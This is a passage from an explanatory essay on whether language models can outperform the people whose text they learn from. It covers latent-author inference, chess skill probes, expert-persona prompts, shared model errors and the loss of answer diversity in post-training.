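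Andreas gives the example of a text that starts "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, but to continue the sentence plausibly, a model has to work out what else a believer would think. He concludes that a model trained on people who disagree has no belief of its own about such a claim, and that only the authors it models in a given context have beliefs.

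*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compares a language model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to the things those laws govern. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, even though the laws of physics governed everything the student did. In the same way, a model's wrong answer may reflect the character that the prompt set up rather than the limits of the model. According to the essay, a predictor can simulate characters of any competence up to the limit of its own power, and a better predictor isn't more likely to simulate competent ones.

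In terms of this formula, the ceiling theorem of Zhang and colleagues assumes that all authors have equal weight in every context. When the wording shifts the weights, the theorem no longer applies, and the model can do better or worse than the average author.

### How expert wording changes the answer

Suppose 10% of the people who write about a question are experts, and 90% of the experts but only 20% of the others answer it correctly. Everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer. If nothing in the prompt indicates who is writing, the ideal forecast assigns the right answer a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The wrong answer has the remaining 0.73, so a model that makes this forecast always gives the wrong answer at temperature zero.

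Now suppose the prompt contains wording that an expert is 20 times as likely to use as anyone else. The odds that an expert is writing rise from 1:9 to 20:9, or a probability of 69%. The right answer now has a probability of 68%, so at temperature zero the model always gives it. The model has learned nothing new, and the wording needn't contain any information about the question.

| Likelihood of the wording from an expert, relative to others | Probability that an expert is writing | Probability of the right answer | Answer at temperature zero |
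|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2% | 22% | wrong |
| Equal | 10% | 27% | wrong |
| 5 times | 36% | 45% | wrong |
| 20 times | 69% | 68% | right |
| 100 times | 92% | 84% | right |

The answer changes when an expert is just under seven times as likely as a non-expert to use the wording. This doesn't require any single phrase to be strong evidence. If thirty small signs are independent and each is 10% more likely to come from an expert, together they are about 17 times as likely to.

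The model's own answers also become evidence about the author. Suppose it samples an answer at temperature 1 after the expert wording and then gets a second question of the same kind. If the first answer was right, the probability of an expert author rises to 91%, and the second answer is right 84% of the time. If the first answer was wrong, the probability of an expert falls to 22%, and the second answer is right only 35% of the time. Andreas points out that a model doesn't start out committed to any set of beliefs. Information about the author enters the text as the model samples each token. This effect could partly explain why the models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* made more errors when their earlier errors were in the context, although that experiment didn't test this explanation.

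### Traces of the author inside the network

The formula describes what an ideal predictor would do, and a real one might predict text without representing authors at all. To test whether a network would learn to represent them, Andreas made up an encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. One kind believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single, unidentified author. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each.

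The encyclopedia was contradictory, but the network learned to keep its articles consistent. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an author who believes A, 33% fitted one who believes B, and the other 36% fitted only an author who believes both. A simple classifier could identify the author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, which may be about the best any method could do. If each token is one statement, and the sets are equally large and don't overlap, then about 6% of authors who believe both will by chance take their first five statements from a single set. About 2% of all articles would therefore look like the work of the wrong author.

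Andreas also showed that the network used this information. When he set its starting state to the average for articles by authors who believe A, 89% of what it generated was type A.

Real text has no such clean types, and the models of the time often failed to simulate a consistent author. GPT-3 wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then that she had always made it for them as a child, a contradiction that no coherent person would have written. Andreas says the studies he surveys show that models represent narrow parts of an author's beliefs and goals, but not that they represent these in general.

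Skill is the property that matters most for the ceiling argument, and chess is a good domain for studying it because players have ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models on 16 million Lichess games, given as strings of characters without player ratings. He then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, which has 50 million parameters, and 69.3% of the time on a network of the same design with random parameters. About 21 percentage points of the probe's accuracy therefore came from what the model had learned.

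A probe can find information that the model never uses. To rule this out, Karvonen averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players'. Adding the difference to the model's activity should make it play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The table shows the larger model's win rates against the weakest level of Stockfish, which he rates at roughly 1300, over 5,000 games in each condition.

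| Starting position | Skill lowered | Unchanged | Skill raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The second row fits the idea of a latent author. A game that starts with 20 random moves looks like one between terrible players, and Karvonen suggests that the model therefore continued it as they would. Raising the model's skill estimate recovered part of the lost strength, so the model was already able to play better than it had. Random positions may also be harder for a model that has mostly seen normal games, which would explain why it still played much worse from them than from the standard start.

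From the standard starting position, raising the skill estimate hardly helped. Karvonen attributes this to the average player in the training games having a rating of 1690, already above the model's own level. The experiment therefore shows that a model can play below its ability because it has inferred a weak author, but not that it can play better than the people it learned from. When Karvonen raised the estimate too far, the model began to produce illegal moves and random characters.

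### Programs that continue a bug

An older experiment supports the same conclusion for computer code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that continued programs. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The gap in code quality between buggy and clean prompts was wider for larger models.

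*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, attributes the effect of buggy prompts to the training data. Buggy code is more likely than other code to be followed by more bugs, so a model that expects them predicts the data better. Larger models were more sensitive to signs of a careless programmer, but the paper adds that they still wrote more correct code in absolute terms, even after buggy prompts.

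But a bug in the prompt can also make completions worse without leading the model to infer a worse programmer. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models partly written functions and tested whether the finished code worked. With a clean beginning, 41.1% to 54.9% of the completions passed, depending on the model. With a potential bug in the beginning, 0.5% to 3.1% passed, fewer than with no beginning at all. In some cases, the models wrote the same completions as for the clean beginning. A model that had inferred a worse programmer should have changed its completions, so in those cases it had probably missed the bug. In others, the models changed their completions but still failed to work around the bug, perhaps because good code rarely contains such workarounds.

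The inference about the author explains such results best when the buggy code is separate from the code the model has to write, because otherwise the bug also makes the task harder.

Later models still had trouble with code of this kind. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4, on bug-prone code. On average, they wrote about as many buggy completions as correct ones. GPT-4 was right 12.27% of the time, compared with 29.85% on ordinary code. Of the bugs the models produced, 44.44% were identical to bugs that programmers had made and later fixed. This is good evidence that models repeat people's mistakes, but it can be explained without a latent author. A model could have memorised the old code, or done badly on the same passages for the same reasons people did.

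Karvonen's results are the better evidence that models track an author's skill, because he measured the models' estimate of skill and changed it directly. However, his models played only chess, and all the code models in these studies are now old.

### Sutskever's wise person

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, replying that one could ask a smart enough network, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" Such a person may not exist, but he thought there was a good chance the network could extrapolate how they would behave.

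When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people. To predict their words very well, a model has to understand what produces them, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. A model that understands how people's characteristics affect what they do could work out how a person would act if they had a combination of characteristics that nobody has. He thought this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

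The proposal can mean two things, which we can distinguish using the formula for latent authors. The request might only raise the weight of the best authors in the data. The forecast is then still an average over real authors, so at temperature 1 the model's chance of answering a question correctly can't exceed that of the author who is best on that question. In the example with the experts, even perfect expert wording couldn't raise the probability of the right answer above 90%. The model could still beat every individual author through skill selection or skill denoising, neither of which requires an imaginary author.

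Sutskever meant something stronger. His wise person would be a new author with their own term in the sum, and the model would have to produce that author's answers even though the data contains none of them.

### What it takes to extrapolate

Suppose a chess position allows an excellent sacrifice and an ordinary-looking second move, and that the data contains only players rated up to 2000.

| Rating | Share who play the sacrifice |
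|---|---|
| 1000 | 2% |
| 1500 | 8% |
| 2000 | 25% |
| 2500 (not in the data) | 57% |
| 3000 (not in the data) | 84% |

In this example, the odds of playing the sacrifice quadruple with every 500 rating points. The sacrifice isn't the most common move at any rating in the data, so neither a vote among all the players nor a perfect imitator of the strongest ones at temperature zero would produce it. But a model that had learned the trend could extrapolate it to a rating of 2500 and play the sacrifice, even if it hadn't learned why the move works.

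To simulate a player stronger than any in its data, the model has to represent skill as a scale that it can extend, instead of learning each group of players separately. Karvonen's experiment suggests that a network can learn something like this scale. Some players in the data must also have found the move that the stronger player would make. If nobody ever plays it, there is no trend to continue, and the model has to find the move by its own calculation, because knowing that a player is stronger isn't enough to identify the move.

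Extrapolation also fails if the trend reverses at higher ratings. Imagine a trap that beginners avoid because they don't notice the bait. Club players notice it and fall in, more often at 2000 than at 1500, while a grandmaster sees through it. Extrapolating from the club players would lead the model into the trap. The data alone doesn't show whether the trend continues or reverses in a new position. The further the model extrapolates, the more reversals it should meet, which gives some reason for Sutskever's "not indefinitely".

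One critic of Sutskever's argument thinks there is a soft cap near the human level. Human language is a very dense record of what people have learned about the world, so models can get much of their knowledge from it with little work. To go beyond that record, they would have to collect evidence from the world, which is far slower. The critic asks why companies would work so hard to get human text if any other data would do. This is a good argument about how quickly models can learn new facts, but it is less convincing about conclusions that already follow from the text and that nobody has drawn.

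Conjecture's essay cites the Decision Transformer as proof that a predictor can outperform the behaviour it learned from. The program learns to predict actions from records of actions and the rewards that followed. To use it, one specifies a high reward, and the program predicts the actions that would lead to it. According to the essay, it performed extremely well even though its training data consisted of random behaviour.

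The program doesn't need a good author, because it can use the rewards to tell good actions from bad ones and can combine the useful parts of several poor attempts. Ordinary text rarely comes with rewards, so a model can learn which essays sound wise but usually not which turned out to be right. The example supports Sutskever's proposal only where the text also records results, as records of chess games do.

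Even a model that can imitate a wiser person might fail if the prompt asks for the answer in the wrong form. The essay considers asking a future model to predict an article from 2,000 years in the future that contains the solution to a difficult problem. A finished article usually presents conclusions without the false starts that led to them, so a model writing it from the first line would have almost no room to work out the solution. The essay recommends asking for the process of finding the truth instead. This fits the experiments on two-step questions, where models did far better when they wrote down the intermediate fact.

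### Telling the model that it is an expert

People often try a simple version of Sutskever's idea by starting a prompt with something like "You are a world-class physicist." *Simulators* quotes a user who told a model to simulate a very smart version of itself and reported that the first thing it wrote was the correct answer. This anecdote doesn't include a comparison with the same prompt without that instruction, so the model might have given the same answer anyway.

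Andreas describes an early test that used TruthfulQA, a set of questions by Lin and colleagues for which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With a neutral prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions.

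The result shows that the models could distinguish many true answers from popular false ones, though 42% of the answers were still wrong. The professor may not fully explain this result, because the same prompt also described the aim of answering truthfully and included examples of true answers to other questions.

More recently, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that such prompts can lower accuracy. It tested descriptions of an expert, called personas, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Every version lowered accuracy in all four groups of subjects. The shortest lowered it the least, to 68.0%.

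On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks scored out of ten, long personas raised the score in five of eight categories and lowered it in the other three.

| Category | Change in score with an expert persona |
|---|---|
| Extracting information | +0.65 |
| Science and technology | +0.60 |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

Writing, role-play and reasoning also improved. The paper's explanation is that a model acquires its factual knowledge and its ability to classify during pretraining, and can use them without instructions. A persona adds instructions, which can interfere with this. That fits the results on the exam, in coding and in the humanities, but it is less clear why mathematics got slightly worse and science got better.

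A persona may also help so little because post-training has already largely fixed the latent author in today's models as a knowledgeable assistant. Suppose that in the earlier example the probability of an expert author is 95% before the user adds anything. Wording that an expert is 20 times as likely to use as a non-expert then raises the probability of the right answer only from 86.5% to 89.8%. With a 10% chance of an expert author, the same wording raised it from 27% to 68%. This could reconcile the improvement on TruthfulQA with the lack of one on MMLU, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

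It doesn't explain why accuracy would fall. One possible reason is that real experts rarely introduce themselves as world-class. They use the vocabulary of their field and answer the question directly. Someone who calls a speaker the greatest physicist alive is more likely to be writing a novel, an advertisement or a fan page. If only 5% of the texts that start this way came from experts, the introduction would lower the probability of the right answer in the example from 27% to 23.5%.

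So a model asked to write as a genius may produce what people imagine a genius would say. A novelist can portray a brilliant mathematician without knowing more mathematics than the reader. The latent author of that scene is the novelist, so a model that continues it accurately will write mathematics at the novelist's level. Fictional detectives are a more complicated case, because their authors choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards, which makes the detective seem to reason better than the author could. Such a story, like the list of primes, may be harder to predict than to write, but the detective's reasoning only has to work in a world that the author arranged for it.

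It is hard to tell real insight from imagined insight by reading the answers, because readers share the novelist's idea of how a genius talks. A better test would use questions with checkable answers and compare the persona with a plain prompt on the same model. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* did this using an exam with known answers. Its results are evidence against the idea that a flattering description is enough to make a model more accurate. They don't test Sutskever's proposal directly, because no exam of that kind requires more insight than its writers had.

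### Predictor or simulator

Researchers disagree about whether "simulator" is a good word for a model that does all this. The most critical review posted under *Simulators* rejects its central idea. The reviewer takes simulating a system to mean working out how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly. Simulating the world that produced the training data in this way would take far more computing power than any model has. When GPT-4 is given an arithmetic problem or a difficult geography question, it probably uses most of its computation to solve the problem and little to imitate the mind of whoever wrote it.

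The reviewer's strongest example is a hash followed by the text it came from. The writer started with the text, so a model that simulated the writer would have no way to work out the text from the hash. To predict the text, the model would need a method that the writer never used.

Defenders of the essay mostly accept that language models are predictors and don't run a detailed simulation of anything. One suggests that a language model simulates authors the way GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, simulates the weather. Traditional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into small cells and calculate the physics of each, whereas GraphCast learned regularities from past weather and predicts well with far less computation. Another defender would drop the word "simulation" but keep the distinction between a model and the characters it produces, including a chatbot's friendly assistant.

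The remaining dispute is partly about words, but the two descriptions suggest different limits. If a model can only act through some simulated author, its answers can be no better than those of the best author it can depict, and exceeding the data requires an imaginary one. If the model solves problems directly, it may have an ability that belongs to no author. The observer in Yudkowsky's comparison, who can play someone else's mistakes on stage, has skills that she doesn't show while acting. Naming a more impressive character in a prompt may not bring out such skills in a model.

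*Simulators* itself notes that many predictions, such as the year in a date, have little to do with anyone's choices and are better described as reports on how the world is. In Cunningham's record of where Venus was observed, for example, the best forecast depends on where Venus is, no matter how little the observer understood about its orbit.

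## Do models repeat the consensus and miss expert insight?

A model that can imitate many kinds of author may still give nearly everyone the same conventional answer. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), explain why this might happen. They compare large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, and think it a mistake to see them as intelligent agents. They think a model condenses text much as a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. The result is useful but leaves out most of the detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

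Models are trained to produce probabilities that are accurate on average. Farrell and colleagues infer that models tend to be most accurate in situations common in their data and least accurate in rare or new ones, and that this could make culture more uniform. The way the loss is added up supports their inference about accuracy. An error on a phrase that occurs a million times adds a million times as much to the total loss as the same error on a phrase that occurs once, so a network with limited capacity reduces its loss far more by getting the common phrase right. A new idea in a field first appears in a few papers, while the view it challenges is repeated across textbooks, lecture notes and exam answers.

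They think models might go beyond repeating what is common by revealing patterns that no individual has noticed, and they suggest having different models debate one another. They also write that developers have mostly trained models "to regurgitate routine information as helpful assistants", which puts part of the blame on how companies use the technology. *AI as Social Technology*, a later article that builds on theirs, again likens models to libraries and markets.

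### When one source in twenty is right

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were among the few who blamed a bacterium, and they later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Their view appeared in only a small part of the medical literature of the time.

Suppose 100 specialists each write one answer to a question like this. Eighty give the textbook answer, which is wrong. Five give the right answer, and the other fifteen each make a different mistake. If we treat each answer as a single token, a perfect imitator answers as follows.

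| Temperature | Right answer | Textbook answer | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5% | 34.2% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at a low temperature made ChessFormer better than the players it learned from. In this case, a low temperature also removes the scattered mistakes, but the right answer is removed with them. Raising the temperature brings back the right answer, along with far more mistakes.

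At temperature 1, a model gives the right answer as often as it appears in the training data. Someone who samples 20 answers has a 64% chance of seeing the right one at least once, but would have to pick it out from about 16 copies of the textbook answer and three other mistakes. At temperature 0.5, the chance of seeing it falls to about 7%.

Another common setting, top-p, can remove a minority view even at temperature 1. With top-p at 0.9, the program keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If 92 of the specialists had given the textbook answer and five had given the correct one, the model could never give the correct answer. Several of the studies below use this setting, so even their results at temperature 1 leave out some of the rarest answers.

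As with the expert wording discussed earlier, a prompt that sounds like the dissenters could make their answer the most likely one. For example, a question that mentions bacteria in a stomach biopsy might do this. But dissenters often use the same vocabulary as their colleagues and differ in little except their view. The prompt may then have to state that view, and a user who can state it has less need of the model.

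The example also assumes that the textbook is wrong. When specialists split 80 to 5, the 80 are usually right, and to an outsider the five correct dissenters look much like the fifteen people who are mistaken. A model that always gave the specialists' majority answer would be more accurate than most people on most subjects, including specialists outside their own fields. It would do worse than the best specialists mainly on questions where their colleagues hadn't yet caught up. Once the textbooks change, a model built the same way gives the new answer, as it would for ulcers today.

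### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA, the 2021 test used with the Professor Smith prompt, checks for a cruder kind of consensus. According to *TruthFlow* (2025), it has 817 questions in 38 categories, and each question has one best answer, several other correct answers and some incorrect ones. One scoring method directly measures whether the most likely answer is the true one, by counting how often the model gives the best answer a higher probability than all the others.

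Later models can do much better, although the evidence comes from small samples. *TriEval* (2026) used 30 of the questions. Llama 3 8B got 40.0% right, Mistral 7B 63.3% and Gemma 2 9B 83.3%. Claude Haiku scored zero because it wrote explanations and the scoring program accepted only a single letter. The other three models are all small, so size can't be the main reason their scores differ.

A high score on TruthfulQA doesn't prove that a model has learned to reject misconceptions. The questions have been public for years, so newer models may have seen the answers. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also found that the true answers are longer and more hedged than the false ones. A simple classifier that used this difference in style to tell them apart scored 0.731, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that merely favours cautious wording would therefore gain points.

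*MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions about misconceptions in the physics of magnetic resonance imaging. Claude Opus 4.6 got all ten right. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got nine and missed the same question, while Llama 3.3 70B missed that question and one other. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often models repeat misconceptions, but the results show that these models don't simply repeat whatever most people believe about a technical subject.

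Skill selection would explain such results, since few laypeople write about the physics of MRI. Also, the better known a misconception becomes, the more often a question about it is followed by an explanation of why it is false. This helps a model only where specialists are right and have written down the correction, so tests of popular misconceptions are weak evidence about cases like the ulcers.

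### Questions from specialists

If models are least accurate where text is scarce, they should struggle with the law of a country outside the English-speaking world. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 1,042 questions that legal experts had checked. The models ran at temperature zero with no internet access, so the results show their default answers without looking anything up.

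On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top. On questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. About half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or didn't exist. Models whose answers seemed more relevant to the question tended to be less correct, so a reader without legal training would have had trouble noticing the errors.

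This only partly fits the theory, although it looks like a fluent summary that lacks the specialist's detail. The models did best on written questions of medium complexity. They did worse on simple ones, such as which judge decided a case, and on hard ones, such as how to resolve a conflict between two rules. A model whose only weakness was a lack of original insight should have done best on the simple questions. Many of those ask for facts that few texts mention, so the better explanation is that the models hadn't learned enough Colombian law. Giving the same test on a better-documented legal system would show how much this scarcity matters, but Manrique and colleagues didn't do that.

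Some evidence from American law suggests that a model's conventional answer can satisfy specialists. Manrique and colleagues cite a blind study by Salinas and colleagues in which sixteen law professors rated short answers by models and by their peers, and preferred the models' answers. This supports the reply that specialist consensus already beats most individuals, though the professors may have preferred some answers that were incorrect.

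Research requires more than knowing the consensus. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) scored models' free-form answers separately for technical detail and for how well they matched the approach the researchers had actually taken. GPT-5.4 scored 6.21 for detail and 3.30 for the match, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.71 and 2.31. The answers were detailed but missed what the researchers had specifically done. But a research question usually allows several sound approaches, so an answer that proposes a different one isn't necessarily conventional.

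### Different models, the same mistakes

Farrell and colleagues suggest having different models debate, which would help most if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two public leaderboards. One had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

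Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models are both right on 75% of questions, both wrong on 15%, and only one is right on the rest. If they gave the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both were wrong, about 6% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If they did so in 60% of those cases, almost 11% would be.

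The same problem affects models that grade other models. In tests by Kim and colleagues, each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their errors as correct when it made the same errors. It also marked stronger models' correct answers as wrong when it had got those questions wrong itself. A grader that shares the majority's mistake would therefore tend to favor that mistake over a correct minority answer.

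Models that get a question wrong don't always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions, with ten options each, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong option. Across the questions, the actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

Random guessing is a weak comparison, because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and these mislead people too. When two accurate models both miss a question, it probably has an unusually tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. The results therefore show that models share blind spots, but not that they share more of them than a group of specialists from the same university would.

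### Time is a river

Questions without a single right answer show more clearly how narrow a model's range of answers is. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They report detailed results for 25 of the models. To measure how similar the answers were, they converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists.

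In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to the same request from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Randomly paired answers, most of them to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues report that metaphors about time from 25 models formed two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

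In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to the comparison with answers to different requests, which are bound to differ. The fairer comparison is with pairs of answers that give different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured sameness therefore comes from the shared topic and format. Some of it remains, since the same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that its random pairs only indicate the scale and aren't a matched baseline.

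The recheck also disputes the finding that the answers form two groups, though it found hardly more variety. Of the 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. Of 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% mentioned a river, and there were many rarer comparisons, such as to a pickpocket or a glacier. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

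Neither paper includes writing by people given the same instructions, so neither can show whether people would mention rivers less often. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. Models' writing is therefore probably more uniform than people's. But a model that always compares time to a river has made no mistake, so this uniformity is little evidence about expertise.

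### Ten words as different as possible

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison. It compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025 on a simple word task. The task is to list ten words that differ from one another as much as possible, and the score is the average distance in meaning between them. Each model produced 500 lists.

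Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people. GPT-4's average score rose to 85.6 as the temperature increased, which was higher than 72% of the human scores. The researchers also measured how widely the meaning ranged in haikus and film synopses, and people clearly outscored GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on both.

The gap between the models and the best people comes partly from how the researchers compared them. They chose the top half of people by their scores on this same task, and some of those people probably scored higher than they usually would. They compared that half with the average of all of a model's lists, although the better half of those lists would also score above that average.

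The scores overstate the models' performance in another respect. Each list is scored separately, so a model could do well by giving the same good list every time. GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70%. People's most common word, "car", appeared in only 1.4% of their lists. So 500 people would produce a far wider range of words than 500 runs of a model with a similar average score. The repetition fell when the researchers raised the temperature, which suggests that GPT-4 could produce a wider range of words than it usually did.

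Larger models may not close the gap on this task. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters on it and found that additional size helped less and less. The task also measures distance between words, whereas scientific insight has to be right as well as unusual.

### Data, prediction and post-training

The training data, the prediction objective and post-training could each make answers narrow. The prediction objective alone doesn't favour the consensus beyond its share of the data, because the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match how often each continuation actually occurs.

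Base models give more varied answers than post-trained models. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports that answers from the base version of Llama 3 8B were 3.15 times as diverse as those from the post-trained version, but the post-trained version's answers scored 5.95 times as high for quality. Some of the variety lost in post-training therefore came from bad answers.

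But a base model can become narrow without any post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked three base models to complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the sentence, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of completions, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The opening sounds like a chatbot, and the models apparently predict that a chatbot will be conventional.

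That expectation must come from the data, but in a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that how often a comparison appeared in the training text wasn't enough to predict whether a model would favour it. They suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because it may have seen more text written in the style of an assistant. If so, some of a base model's narrowness could come from the post-training of older chatbots whose answers are now on the web.

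They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples. Adding one example of a comparison that the model already favoured raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. One example of the sixth most common comparison left that comparison's share at 1% to 12%, and one example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect. Five to seven copies of an implausible comparison were enough for the model to adopt it, so their conclusion that fine-tuning amplifies convergence but doesn't introduce it is too strong. Still, a few examples have much more effect when they repeat what the model already favours, which puts a rare expert view at a disadvantage.

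*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much diversity Olmo 3 7B, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, loses at each stage of post-training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage in percentage points, with the base model set to 100%.

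| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss in the Think version came from imitating example answers, which is itself next-token prediction. The examples came from only two other models, so Think learned to predict a narrow set of authors. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage. It's therefore misleading to blame post-training as if it were always a different kind of training, since much of the loss here came from next-token prediction on uniform data.

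Some of the loss is also desirable. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones. The narrowing accounted for 38% of the loss on short programming problems and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a required format. In creative writing, both Think and Instruct lost about 63% of their variety, but an automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

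Training on rewards can also turn a small preference into a large one. For a common form of reinforcement learning, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the best possible result as

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$ to question $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ controls how hard training pushes. In the earlier example, the odds of the right answer against the textbook answer are 1 to 16. If raters prefer the right answer by enough to raise $\beta r$ by 2.8, the odds become even. If they prefer the familiar answer by the same margin, the odds fall to 1 to 256. Post-training can therefore rescue a minority view or bury it, depending on whether the source of the rewards can tell that it is right.

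### Leaving out an idea and lacking it

A model that gives only the textbook answer may still be able to produce the better one. The earlier tests of prompts suggest this is sometimes true, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The rare metaphors had appeared without any special request. Karouzos and colleagues report a similar pattern in correctness. On school mathematics problems, the base model's usual accuracy was 56% and the Think version's was 93%, but every version solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. However, a user without an answer key wouldn't know which attempt to trust.

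Dierking and colleagues tested the distinction by training copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one end of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, each expressing one end of the value. When asked a neutral question, the models soon chose the favoured end almost every time. With further training, they also became worse at arguing for or choosing the other end when told to.

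In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which action matched the view it had been asked to take. It seldom refused. For a while, some versions could still write arguments for the neglected view after they had stopped choosing it from a list, but more training weakened that ability too. Further training only on recognising the two views restored much of the ability and left the default answer mostly unchanged. So a view that a model doesn't give by default may be available at first and harder to elicit later, and the loss can be at least partly reversible.

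These experiments used deliberately one-sided training and questions about values, so they don't show how often commercial models lose correct but unpopular ideas. Abreu and colleagues came closer with their experiment on rarely known facts, but no consensus contradicted those facts. A direct test would use questions where most specialists agreed on the wrong answer, a few had published the right one, and later evidence settled the matter. The model's training data would have to end before that evidence appeared.

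## Have models predicted outcomes better than experts?

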